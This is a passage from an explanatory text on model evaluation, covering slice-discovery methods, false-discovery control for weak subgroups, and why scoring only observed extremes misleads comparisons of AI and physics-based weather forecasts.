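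The program saves time by ruling out combinations it has not yet counted. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove cases, so rainy nights can't outnumber rainy scenes or night scenes, or contain more errors than either. The program uses these limits to calculate the highest score a combination could reach. If that score is not above both zero and the K-th best score so far, the program skips the combination and every narrower one inside it. Suppose 1,000 motorway scenes contain only 3 of the 274 errors. No slice of motorway scenes can then contain more than 1.1% of the errors, so the program never has to check motorways in rain, at night or in heavy traffic.

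The result is exact because this pruning removes only slices that could not be among the top K. But the search covers only recorded attributes, and the tester must first divide continuous ones, such as temperature, into ranges.

### Clustering what a network has learned

Images and sounds often have few recorded attributes. As in the chest-drain study, a program can instead cluster the cases by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent them.

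*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used embeddings from networks trained on images together with text, such as CLIP. These networks place a picture and a matching caption close together, so a cluster can later be described in words.

To form the clusters, Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the test cases as a blend of several groups. Group j has a share πⱼ of the cases, a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings z, and its own frequencies of true labels y and predictions ŷ. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that maximize

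Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ · p(zᵢ | j) · p(yᵢ | j)^γ · p(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

With γ = 0, the procedure groups images by similarity alone. Raising γ favours groups whose members also share a label and a prediction. X-rays that show a collapsed lung and no drain, and that the network misclassified as healthy, can then form their own group, even if they look much like X-rays it classified correctly. If γ is too high, the images in a group may have nothing in common except the type of error.

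To describe a cluster, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the whole class from that of the cluster. The difference indicates what sets the cluster apart. Domino then searches a list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches that difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino, their method for finding weak slices, on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. They made some slices rare, tied others to a misleading clue, and gave others a high share of wrong labels. Domino identified only 36% of these known slices, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of the combinations.

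### Newer methods

Domino's descriptions come from a separate network, so they may not reflect why the tested model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by working with concept bottleneck models. These models first predict understandable concepts, such as a bird's size or the presence of water, and then predict the class from those concepts alone.

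CB-SLICE starts with the test cases the model got wrong. It sets each concept to present or absent, measures how much the predicted class changes, and keeps the concepts with the largest effect. It then clusters the errors by the model's confidence in those concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. Finally, it changes the concepts again to find which ones determine whether a case belongs to a cluster, and uses those concepts to describe the cluster.

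The comparison with Domino used four image collections, each with two known weak groups. For each weak group, the researchers took the cluster that matched it best and counted how many of the cluster's ten most typical cases belonged to the group. They also measured the group's share of the whole cluster. These are the results for models that learned concepts and classes together:

| Collection | Top ten, Domino | Top ten, CB-SLICE | Whole cluster, Domino | Whole cluster, CB-SLICE |
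|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 62% | 83% | 24% | 76% |
| CelebA (faces) | 64% | 84% | 53% | 66% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 86% | 91% | 40% | 86% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 41% | 100% | 2% | 95% |

The best-matching cluster was identified using the known weak groups, which a tester in practice would not have. Konforti and colleagues therefore suggest starting with clusters whose members lie close together and share the same wrong prediction. In MNIST-Sum, where the model adds two handwritten digits, this led them to a failure they had not planted. The model often read a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave 5 as the sum instead of 6.

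The concepts also helped show that reliance on the background doesn't fully explain the model's errors on Waterbirds, a dataset known for this problem. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, and one cluster of errors depended on the concept "medium size". About 94% of the birds with that label were waterbirds, so the model was likely to misclassify a land bird that it took for medium-sized.

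CB-SLICE needs labels for the concepts, and it can't find a failure that those concepts don't describe. If the model being tested has no concept layer, the tester has to train a second model, whose weak slices could differ from those of the first. The clusters also contain only errors, so to learn how often the model fails on medium-sized land birds, the tester must also count the ones it got right.

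Another approach is to ask a person for help during the search. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, start from single errors that may belong to a wider pattern. For example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Perhaps the model treats colder places as further north. In active slice discovery, a program proposes further cases, an annotator decides whether they belong to the same pattern, and the program uses each answer to choose the next case.

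Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on online comments labeled for toxicity, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model. After 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available, a small neural network identified which comments belonged to a slice called "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy. Asking for labels on the comments the program was least sure about worked better than asking about random or deliberately varied ones. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels to learn, probably because the comments in each share certain words. On "disagree" and "sad", a simpler classifier hardly improved over the first 1,000 labels.

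These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common each slice is, because always answering "no" scores well on a rare slice, as with Finley's tornado forecasts. The slices also came from existing human annotations, so the experiment measures how easily a program can learn which examples belong to a slice, not how well it finds slices on which a model fails.

### Monitoring medical image models

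A hospital that already uses a diagnostic model may not learn a new patient's correct diagnosis for some time. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, therefore removed the true labels from Domino's mixture model, so that it can assign new patients to groups using only the images and the diagnostic model's predictions. They fitted 15 groups on one set of images and scored the diagnostic model in each group on another set. Scoring still requires the correct diagnoses.

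In a first test, they added two kinds of artificial mark to chest X-rays so that each was a misleading clue to the disease. They treated one mark as known to the tester and the other as hidden. Splitting the results by the known mark missed the much larger performance gap that the hidden mark caused, but splitting them by the discovered groups revealed it.

They then looked for an enlarged heart on unaltered X-rays from CheXpertPlus, an extension of the CheXpert collection. Accuracy was around 90% in most of the discovered groups but below 60% in some. Splitting the images by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group that weak, and the discovered groups didn't correspond to sex, age or ethnicity. The 22,281 test images average about 1,500 per group, so chance can't explain a gap of 30 points unless the weak groups are very small.

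However, the method may explain part of the gap. The clustering uses the model's predicted probabilities, so one group could just be the images the model was unsure about. The model's accuracy on that group would be low even if the patients had nothing else in common.

The most striking result has a similar problem. On a collection of skin images, the model was only 5% accurate for one group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones. That is about 37 correct answers, so the model must have called at least 680 of the harmless lesions malignant. The group therefore consists mostly of false alarms rather than missed cancers. Because malignant lesions are rare, any group that consists largely of alarms will have low accuracy. If the model had raised an alarm for every image in this group, its accuracy would have been 2.3%. The group could still be useful if its lesions share a feature that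 triggers the alarms. Bissoto and colleagues found that the groups matched the colour and size of the lesions well, but splitting by those features alone didn't reveal the same gaps.

### Subsets where better models do worse

Slice discovery usually examines one model. A hospital choosing among several models also needs to know whether the one that performs best elsewhere will perform best for its own patients. Earlier studies suggested that it would, because models that scored higher on data like their training data usually also scored higher on data from a new source. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that this overall pattern can hide large subsets of the new data on which the models that scored higher on familiar data tend to score lower.

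They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded each model's accuracy on familiar data. They also recorded which of the new cases it got right. Their algorithm, OODSelect, gives every new case a weight sᵢ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimize

correlation(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the selected cases) + λ(S − Σᵢ sᵢ)²

The correlation is across models. The second term keeps the number of selected cases close to a chosen size S. If the correlation becomes negative, models that are better on familiar data tend to be worse on the selected cases.

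On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a selected subset of 55,000. For each dataset, the researchers reported the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3:

| New data | Cases | Largest subset | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 75% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 50% |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 40% |
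| Photographs of objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

This table is the source of a claim by Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (quoted in Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). The percentages measure the size of a subset in which the ranking of models tends to reverse, and a correlation of −0.3 is a weak tendency. If both accuracies follow a bell curve, a model two standard deviations above average on familiar data is expected to be 0.6 standard deviations below average on the subset. That is worse than about 73% of the models, but far from last. The percentages also don't show how accurate any model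 is on the subset.

Since the algorithm searches for a negative correlation, finding one proves little by itself. The researchers therefore selected the cases with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. For the chest X-rays, they also put each family of network designs entirely in one group or the other, which weakened the negative correlation but did not remove it. Random subsets had strongly positive correlations. The cases that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so the selected cases are not just the hard ones.

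All these checks used new models on the same cases, so they don't show that the next 10,000 patients would contain a similar subset, and there is no simple rule for deciding which patients would belong to it. The selected X-rays differed only slightly from the full set in recorded conditions. For example, 68% of them had a label for a less common disorder of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all the images. The researchers also asked language and vision models to describe the subsets, but the descriptions were unreliable. One described a subset of ordinary photographs as "x-ray or radiographic".

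### How many discovered slices are real?

A search through many slices will find some that look bad only by chance. If a tester checks 41 independent properties that don't affect the error rate, with a 5% risk of a false finding for each, the risk of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or 88%. Sagadeeva and Boehm argued that a short list of results, a large minimum size and manual inspection "render false discoveries unlikely". Slice Finder, an earlier program that inspired theirs, included a statistical control for false discoveries.

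*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tests what happens when a tester does check the results. Its procedure, JANUS, takes a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and randomly splits the test cases into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, it calculates a gap for each property, which is the error rate of cases with the property minus the error rate of cases without it.

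To see how large a gap can arise by chance, JANUS creates decoys. It takes the yes/no values of a real property and shuffles them among the cases, so that the decoy applies to the same number of cases but has nothing to do with the errors. With L real properties and K decoys, let R(t) and D(t) be the numbers of each with a gap of at least t in either direction. The estimated share of false discoveries at that threshold is

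(L/K) × D(t) / R(t)

Suppose 6 of 10 properties and 10 of 200 decoys have gaps of at least 25 points. Chance alone would produce about (10/200) × 10 = 0.5 findings among the real properties, so the estimated false share is 0.5/6, or about 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%. It then checks each passing property on the holdout set, where the gap must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

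Repantis and colleagues first applied this to a test with a known difficulty. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 160 questions by looking up codes in linked tables, and got 102 right. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five of them involved questions that needed three lookups, instead of one, to get from a project to its code. The model got 65% of the three-lookup questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the one-lookup questions. These five properties overlap, so they amount to one failure. The sixth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows came late in the tables, 22.5% compared with 50%.

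JANUS confirmed nothing on two public question sets. The same model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on the shorter texts of LongBench v2. SliceLine, which searched a somewhat different set of properties, returned slices with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. A tester who saw only SliceLine's error rates would probably have looked for a cause.

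In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, such a finding mostly disappeared on the holdout set. Of 34 properties, 20 had a gap of at least 10 points on the discovery set, and one of these gaps was larger than those of 95% of the decoys. Questions whose texts were dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the others on the discovery set, but the difference was 5 points on the holdout set.

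### Benjamini–Hochberg and the limits of small tests

The shuffling in JANUS resembles a standard permutation test. For a yes/no property, a tester can calculate the p-value exactly, as the share of all possible shufflings that would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of all L properties from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at most qr/L, and reports the first r properties. Under suitable conditions, the share of false findings is at most q on average over many tests. With 34 properties and q = 10%, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.003 to pass without other low p-values. The property with the 36-point gap had a p-value of 0.008, which would look convincing only if it were the only property tested.

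With q = 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six properties as JANUS in the controlled test and none in the public collections. To compare the two methods' risk of false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any finding would be false. Both methods used the same holdout check.

| Chance of at least one false finding | Benjamini–Hochberg, before holdout | JANUS, before holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout | JANUS, after holdout |
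|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled test | 5.4% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If no decoy has a gap as large as the largest real one, the estimated false share is zero and the property with that gap passes. Among 141 unrelated and independent properties, the largest gap belongs to one of the 41 real ones 29% of the time, close to the 23% in the table. In another run, raising the number of decoys to 1,000 reduced the chance of a false report after the holdout check from 8.4% to 3.7%. For a fixed list of yes/no properties, testers therefore have little reason to prefer decoys to exact p-values with Benjamini–Hochberg, and the holdout check helps with either method.

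Strict checks also miss real failures when the test is small. Repantis and colleagues simulated tests of the same sizes, each with one real pattern. For JANUS to confirm the pattern about 80% of the time, the true gap had to be 36 to 37 points in the first two tests, or 46 to 47 points in LongBench v2. It confirmed gaps of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. JANUS could therefore easily have missed failures that would matter to a user in the public collections, where it confirmed none.

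### From a discovered slice to a test regime

A slice that survives such checks is still only a group of old test cases. To use it as a regime, the tester must be able to tell whether a new case belongs to it. "Cluster 7" is not enough, because the cluster may change when someone refits the mixture model or replaces the embedding network. The regime needs a written rule that two people would apply the same way, such as "no chest drain visible". The rule should not use the true label. If the regime is meant for comparing model versions, the rule should not use the model's prediction either, or each version would be scored on different cases.

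Repeating the search on different splits of the data is a simple way to test whether its findings are stable. Repantis and colleagues divided their 160 questions in 200 new ways and ran JANUS on each split. JANUS confirmed the effect of three lookups in all 200 runs, but the effect of late rows in only 144 and that of one of the combined properties in 132. Every run used the same answers, so the test shows how much a finding depends on the split but does not replace testing on new data.

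A holdout set can supply the fresh cases for scoring the new regime, but only once. If the tester adjusts the regime's definition after seeing the result and scores it on the same holdout set again, that set has become part of the search.

The number of fresh cases needed can be large. For example, a tester might want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of at least 10 points when the true error rate is 55% in the slice and 40% outside it. A planning formula by Repantis and colleagues gives about 280 random cases if half of them belong to the slice, but about 7,100 if only 1% do. Only roughly 70 of those 7,100 cases come from the slice, so it is much more efficient to collect cases from the slice deliberately. That again requires a usable definition of the slice.

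A failure with a plausible mechanism is more likely to recur in new cases. In several questions that needed three lookups, the model returned a code from an intermediate table, as if it had stopped too early. If so, errors should be even more common with four lookups, which a tester can check. Repantis and colleagues offer no such explanation for the late rows, and they treat that result as specific to their experiment. Until someone explains the result or reproduces it on new questions, it belongs on a list of things to investigate.

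## Why does scoring only the extreme events that occurred mislead?

Testers are most tempted to define a regime by the true answer when they study extreme events. After a heatwave, for example, they might take only the places and days where temperatures broke a record and see which model came closest. This selection leaves out every false alarm, so a model can score well just by exaggerating.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) write in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if the public judges forecasters only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. A careful forecaster who gave the event a low but correct probability looks incompetent. Their extreme example is the Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The supreme court later acquitted them.

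### How selection changes the best forecast

Suppose a forecaster has to state a single number x for an uncertain outcome Y. Over all cases, the expected squared error is

E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − E[Y])²

The variance of Y does not depend on the forecast, so the best choice is x = E[Y], the mean of the possible outcomes. If a tester scores only the cases in which Y exceeded a threshold t, the same identity holds with the mean and variance of those cases:

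E[(x − Y)² | Y > t] = Var(Y | Y > t) + (x − E[Y | Y > t])²

The best forecast is now E[Y | Y > t]. This is always above t, so the forecaster does best by predicting an extreme every time, however unlikely one is.

For example, suppose every day has a 90% chance of a high of 30°C and a 10% chance of a high of 40°C. Always forecasting the mean, 31°C, gives a mean squared error of 9, while always forecasting 40°C gives 90. But on the days above 35°C, the first forecast has a squared error of 81 and the second has an error of zero.

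Scoring only the extreme events that occurred can also make an excellent forecaster look worse than a biased one. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part μ, which accounted for a third of the variance, and an unpredictable part. A "perfect" forecaster predicted μ, an "unconditional" one always predicted 0, and an "extremist" predicted μ + 2.5.

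| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

An outcome is usually extreme because both its predictable and unpredictable parts were high, and even the perfect forecast captures only the predictable part. Among outcomes of size y, that part averages y/3, so the perfect forecast falls short by 2y/3 on average. For the largest 5% of outcomes, the average shortfall is about 1.4, whereas the extremist overshoots by only about 1.1.

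Exaggerating improves a forecaster's score on extreme events less when the outcome is easier to predict. The extremist, still adding 2.5, has the smaller squared error on the largest 5% of outcomes only if the unpredictable part makes up more than about 61% of the variance.

### The case against AI weather models

This problem is at the centre of a dispute over AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether such models can forecast weather more extreme than any they were trained on. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed from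 1979 to 2017. In 2020, ERA5 values broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these, because each grid cell and time counts separately.

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all cases, the AI models were more accurate than HRES at most lead times, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time.

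The AI models also forecast too few records. Their forecasts fell short by an amount that grew almost linearly with the margin over the old record, as if each model had a soft limit near the most extreme value in its training data. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and only mildly underestimated heat and wind records. The same pattern appeared in 2018, and HRES kept its advantage across seasons and a wide range of climates.

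Zhang and colleagues checked for the forecaster's dilemma. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down and, at each setting, counted the records it caught and the alarms that were correct. When HRES and GraphCast caught the same share of records, a larger share of HRES's alarms were correct. HRES also had smaller errors in cases where both it and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. Its advantage on observed records was largest at short lead times, when weather is most predictable and exaggerating forecasts would help least.

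The growing shortfall is weaker evidence than it seems. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the mean falls further short as a tester selects more extreme outcomes. The perfect forecaster in the simulation has no upper limit, yet its shortfall of 2y/3 also grows in proportion to y.

### Counting the false alarms

Zhang also co-wrote one of the replies, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and another AI model, Aurora. It checked all four models against the same data, using forecasts for one to ten days ahead from 708 starting times in 2022.

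When they scored only the records that occurred, HRES was generally the best, as before. They call this measure the outcome-weighted mean squared error. They then counted misses and false alarms over all cases. This table converts their rates for heat into counts per 100 records that occurred:

| Model | Records forecast | Hits | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
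| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES had a miss rate of 47% and a false alarm ratio of 65%, compared with 73% and 29% for Aurora. It caught twice as many records as Aurora but raised almost nine times as many false alarms. For a user who acts on the forecasts as they stand, choosing HRES over Aurora avoids 26 misses per 100 records but adds 88 false alarms. This is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

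HRES forecast too many records of some kinds, but about the right number for cold and wind. The AI models forecast far too few of both. Aurora forecast only 15 wind records for every 100 that occurred and missed 90% of the actual ones.

To include false alarms in a single score, Biegert and colleagues used a threshold-weighted squared error proposed by Taggart in 2022. It divides the ordinary squared error into a part below the threshold t and a part above it, and keeps only the part above. For a forecast x and an outcome y, the score is:

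| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Hit (both above t) | (x − y)² |
| Miss (only the outcome above t) | (y − t)² |
| False alarm (only the forecast above t) | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
| Neither above t | 0 |

In the example with days of 30°C and 40°C, a threshold of 35°C gives an average score of 2.5 for always forecasting 31°C and 67.5 for always forecasting 40°C. Lower scores are better, so always forecasting the extreme is no longer the better strategy.

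With this score, HRES did much worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's total score for heat records but 19% of Aurora's.

However, the threshold-weighted score can penalise a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. Suppose the threshold is 40°C. A forecast of 39°C followed by 41°C is a miss and scores 1, while a forecast of 41°C followed by 39°C is a false alarm and scores 3, though both are wrong by 2°C. Biegert and colleagues warn that this factor of three doesn't represent how much worse a false alarm is than a miss for any actual user. For an emergency service that would much rather prepare in vain than miss a heatwave, the score could favour the wrong model. The score also suits AI models trained on squared error, because both the score and the training favour forecasts of the mean.

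The researchers therefore asked whether the models differed in how much information their forecasts contained about coming extremes or only in how readily they forecast them. They divided the score into discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts distinguish different outcomes, and miscalibration, the error that a suitable correction of the forecast values would remove. Discrimination was similar across the models, although Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the difference in score between HRES and the AI models came from miscalibration.

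They also used the relationship between forecasts and outcomes in the test data to convert each model's forecasts into probabilities, and scored those probabilities. On these scores, HRES had no consistent advantage. Aurora was best for heat records ten days ahead, and both Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES for cold records at medium and long lead times. But because the conversion used the test cases, these scores show how well the forecasts could do with a correction fitted to the same data, and a user correcting next year's forecasts might not do as well.

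### Single forecasts and ensembles

Part of the dispute is over whether different kinds of forecast can be compared. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two are not comparable and that testers should compare ensembles. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that represents the range of possible outcomes. If 10 of 50 members exceed a record, the forecast probability of breaking it is 20%.

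One study compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with those from the physics-based IFS ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records exceeded the forecasts of every IFS member, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen.

But this comparison also includes only records that occurred, so an ensemble can score better by being too warm or too widely spread. Only 9% to 16% of records were above all members of a statistically corrected IFS ensemble, about as few as for the AI models, but three days ahead that ensemble forecast records roughly 39% too often. WeatherNext2 forecast about the right number, while the uncorrected IFS ensemble forecast too few.

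The Brier score over all cases is better evidence for the AI ensembles because it also penalizes false alarms. For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected IFS ensemble, WeatherGen 21% better and the corrected IFS ensemble 14% better.

Wessel and colleagues also suggest why HRES's errors on records were small. When a record occurred, HRES was above the IFS ensemble mean more than 80% of the time. They attribute this to HRES being a single simulation, which doesn't shrink toward the mean.

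That can't be the whole explanation. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a forecaster who stated a random draw from the perfect forecast distribution would do worse than one who stated its mean, even on the extremes. On extreme outcomes, the draw would fall short by the same amount on average as the mean does, and its randomness would add about 0.67 to the squared error. Similarly, a simulation drawn at random from a roughly symmetric ensemble would be above the ensemble mean only about half the time, even when a record followed.

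HRES must therefore differ from the ensemble in some other way. It might have better information about the extremes, perhaps because of its finer resolution, or it might tend to forecast temperatures that are too high. It forecast too many heat records, which supports the second explanation for heat, but it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records. It could also benefit from the data that testers use as the truth.

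### Which data count as the truth

No dataset gives the exact temperature everywhere, so researchers compare forecasts with an estimate. Zhang and colleagues compared most AI models with ERA5, and compared HRES with the HRES analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. When they repeated the test with operational AI models and compared every model with the HRES analysis, HRES was still better on record-breaking events. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that this choice slightly favours HRES.

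ERA5 and the HRES analysis often differ on where a record occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 in both. When they used ERA5 as the truth, the advantage of the AI ensembles became inconsistent. For example, the IFS ensemble had a better Brier score for records 72 hours ahead, but not 84 hours ahead.

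A further check used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. This supports the AI ensembles, but not as a reliable warning system on their own, because about half of the station records were above every forecast in those ensembles. For the IFS ensemble, the share was 62% to 63%.

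Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020 and found that the result for heat and cold records reversed when they changed the dataset used as the truth. On the records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES two days ahead when errors were measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were measured against the HRES analysis. For wind records that occurred, HRES had smaller errors with every combination of datasets. The wind result of Zhang and colleagues is therefore more robust than their temperature result, although it still leaves out false alarms.

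### Beyond the old record, and tropical cyclones

If AI models have a limit near the most extreme weather in their training data, they should do worse the further a threshold lies beyond the old record. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this with four AI ensembles. They raised the threshold in steps based on the standard deviation of the yearly extremes for each place and month, and scored every case at every threshold.

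In two-day heat forecasts, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the IFS ensemble at the old record and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. This seems to contradict the idea of a limit, but the 2022 test data contain only 28 grid-cell cases of heat that extreme, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave.

Much of the gain also came from cases in which record heat did not occur. The IFS ensemble forecast record heat 8.3 times too often, so a model could score much better by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases in which record heat did occur, three of the four AI ensembles received a higher penalty than the IFS ensemble. Part of the gain may come from using ERA5 to define the records, because typical temperatures in the IFS model differ from those in ERA5.

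The evidence is stronger for extreme cold because there are 203 cases at the same distance beyond the record. Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles had lower penalties on these cases than the IFS ensemble, and WeatherNext2 roughly halved the average penalty. For wind, one AI ensemble outperformed the IFS ensemble at every threshold and lead time. Two others lost their advantage beyond the record at longer lead times, and the smallest was worse throughout.

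In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, with the IFS ensemble on tropical cyclones from 2025. For each storm, they estimated a probability map from the ensemble members' predicted positions and checked how much probability it gave to the observed position. FGN did better for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data. It also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately, but it underestimated peak winds, which the IFS ensemble predicted more accurately.

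This study includes only storms that occurred. This matters more for detection than for position, because exaggerating a storm's strength doesn't help a model locate it. The observed storm appeared in 79% of FGN's member forecasts and 66% of the IFS ensemble's, but a model that produced cyclones everywhere could also detect nearly every real one. Without days on which no storm formed, a tester can't know how many forecast storms would have been false alarms.

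### How to test forecasts of extremes

Using regimes that are known when the model makes its forecast, as advised earlier, also removes the reward for exaggeration. For example, a tester could score every forecast made while a heatwave was already under way, whatever happened next. For squared error, the best forecast in such a regime is still the mean of the possible outcomes given the available information. Grouping days by measured sunlight, as in the surface-weather study described earlier, can still reward exaggeration because the measurement is not known at forecast time. A failure library of only disasters would also reward exaggeration, so it needs uneventful cases as well.

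Lerch and colleagues note that testers can also safely group cases by the forecast itself. For example, they can take all days on which a model forecast at least 40°C and check whether the average outcome matched the average forecast. But this leaves out the extremes that the model missed. The check by Zhang and colleagues on cases where both models forecast a record also leaves out any record that either model missed.

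To count both misses and false alarms, testers can set a threshold in advance and score every forecast against it. Wessel and colleagues did this when they calculated Brier scores for forecasts of whether a record would be broken. The threshold can vary by place and month, as long as it doesn't depend on the outcomes in the test.

A Brier score for one threshold ignores how far the outcome went beyond it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers all thresholds by adding up the Brier scores for every possible value z. The threshold-weighted version adds only those above t:

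∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. If the outcome stays below t, 1{y ≤ z} is 1 throughout and the score is the integral of (1 − F(z))². The score therefore penalizes any probability assigned to extremes that didn't happen.

This is a proper scoring rule, whereas multiplying an ordinary score by a weight that depends on the outcome is not. Lerch and colleagues show that such a weight makes it best to multiply one's true probabilities by the same weight and rescale them. Scoring only the extreme outcomes is a special case, with a weight of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The table gives the results when their three simulated forecasters state full probability distributions:

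| Forecaster | CRPS, extreme outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The threshold-weighted score restores the correct ranking, but it barely distinguishes the perfect forecaster from one with no information about individual cases. It also can't distinguish forecasts that differ only below the threshold, so testers still need an ordinary score.

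Weighting also doesn't make up for a shortage of extreme events. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal distribution with an incorrect, heavier-tailed distribution. They chose the sample size so that about five outcomes would fall in the tail of interest. For thresholds far out in the tail, tests based on weighted scores detected the error much less often than a test based on the ordinary logarithmic score, which uses the forecast density at every outcome.

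Even a proper score doesn't determine the right balance between misses and false alarms for a particular user. Users can set that balance themselves with a probability forecast, but not with a single forecast temperature, whether from HRES or Aurora. If an event has probability p, a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, acting makes sense when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, which is when p is above F/(F + M). If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the user should act at any probability above about 5%.

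### "Fake safety" on the California grid

Exaggeration can also improve a model's score when testers include every case but count only one kind of error. Grid operators worry more about under-predicting demand, which can leave them short of power, than about over-predicting it, which mainly wastes fuel and money. Hong and Lee (2026) studied this problem in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, using hourly demand data from five areas of the California grid between November 2023 and November 2025.

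One of their measures is the reserve an operator needs on top of the forecast to meet demand 99.5% of the time. If y is actual demand and ŷ the forecast, this is the 99.5th percentile of max(0, y − ŷ), with over-predictions counted as zero.

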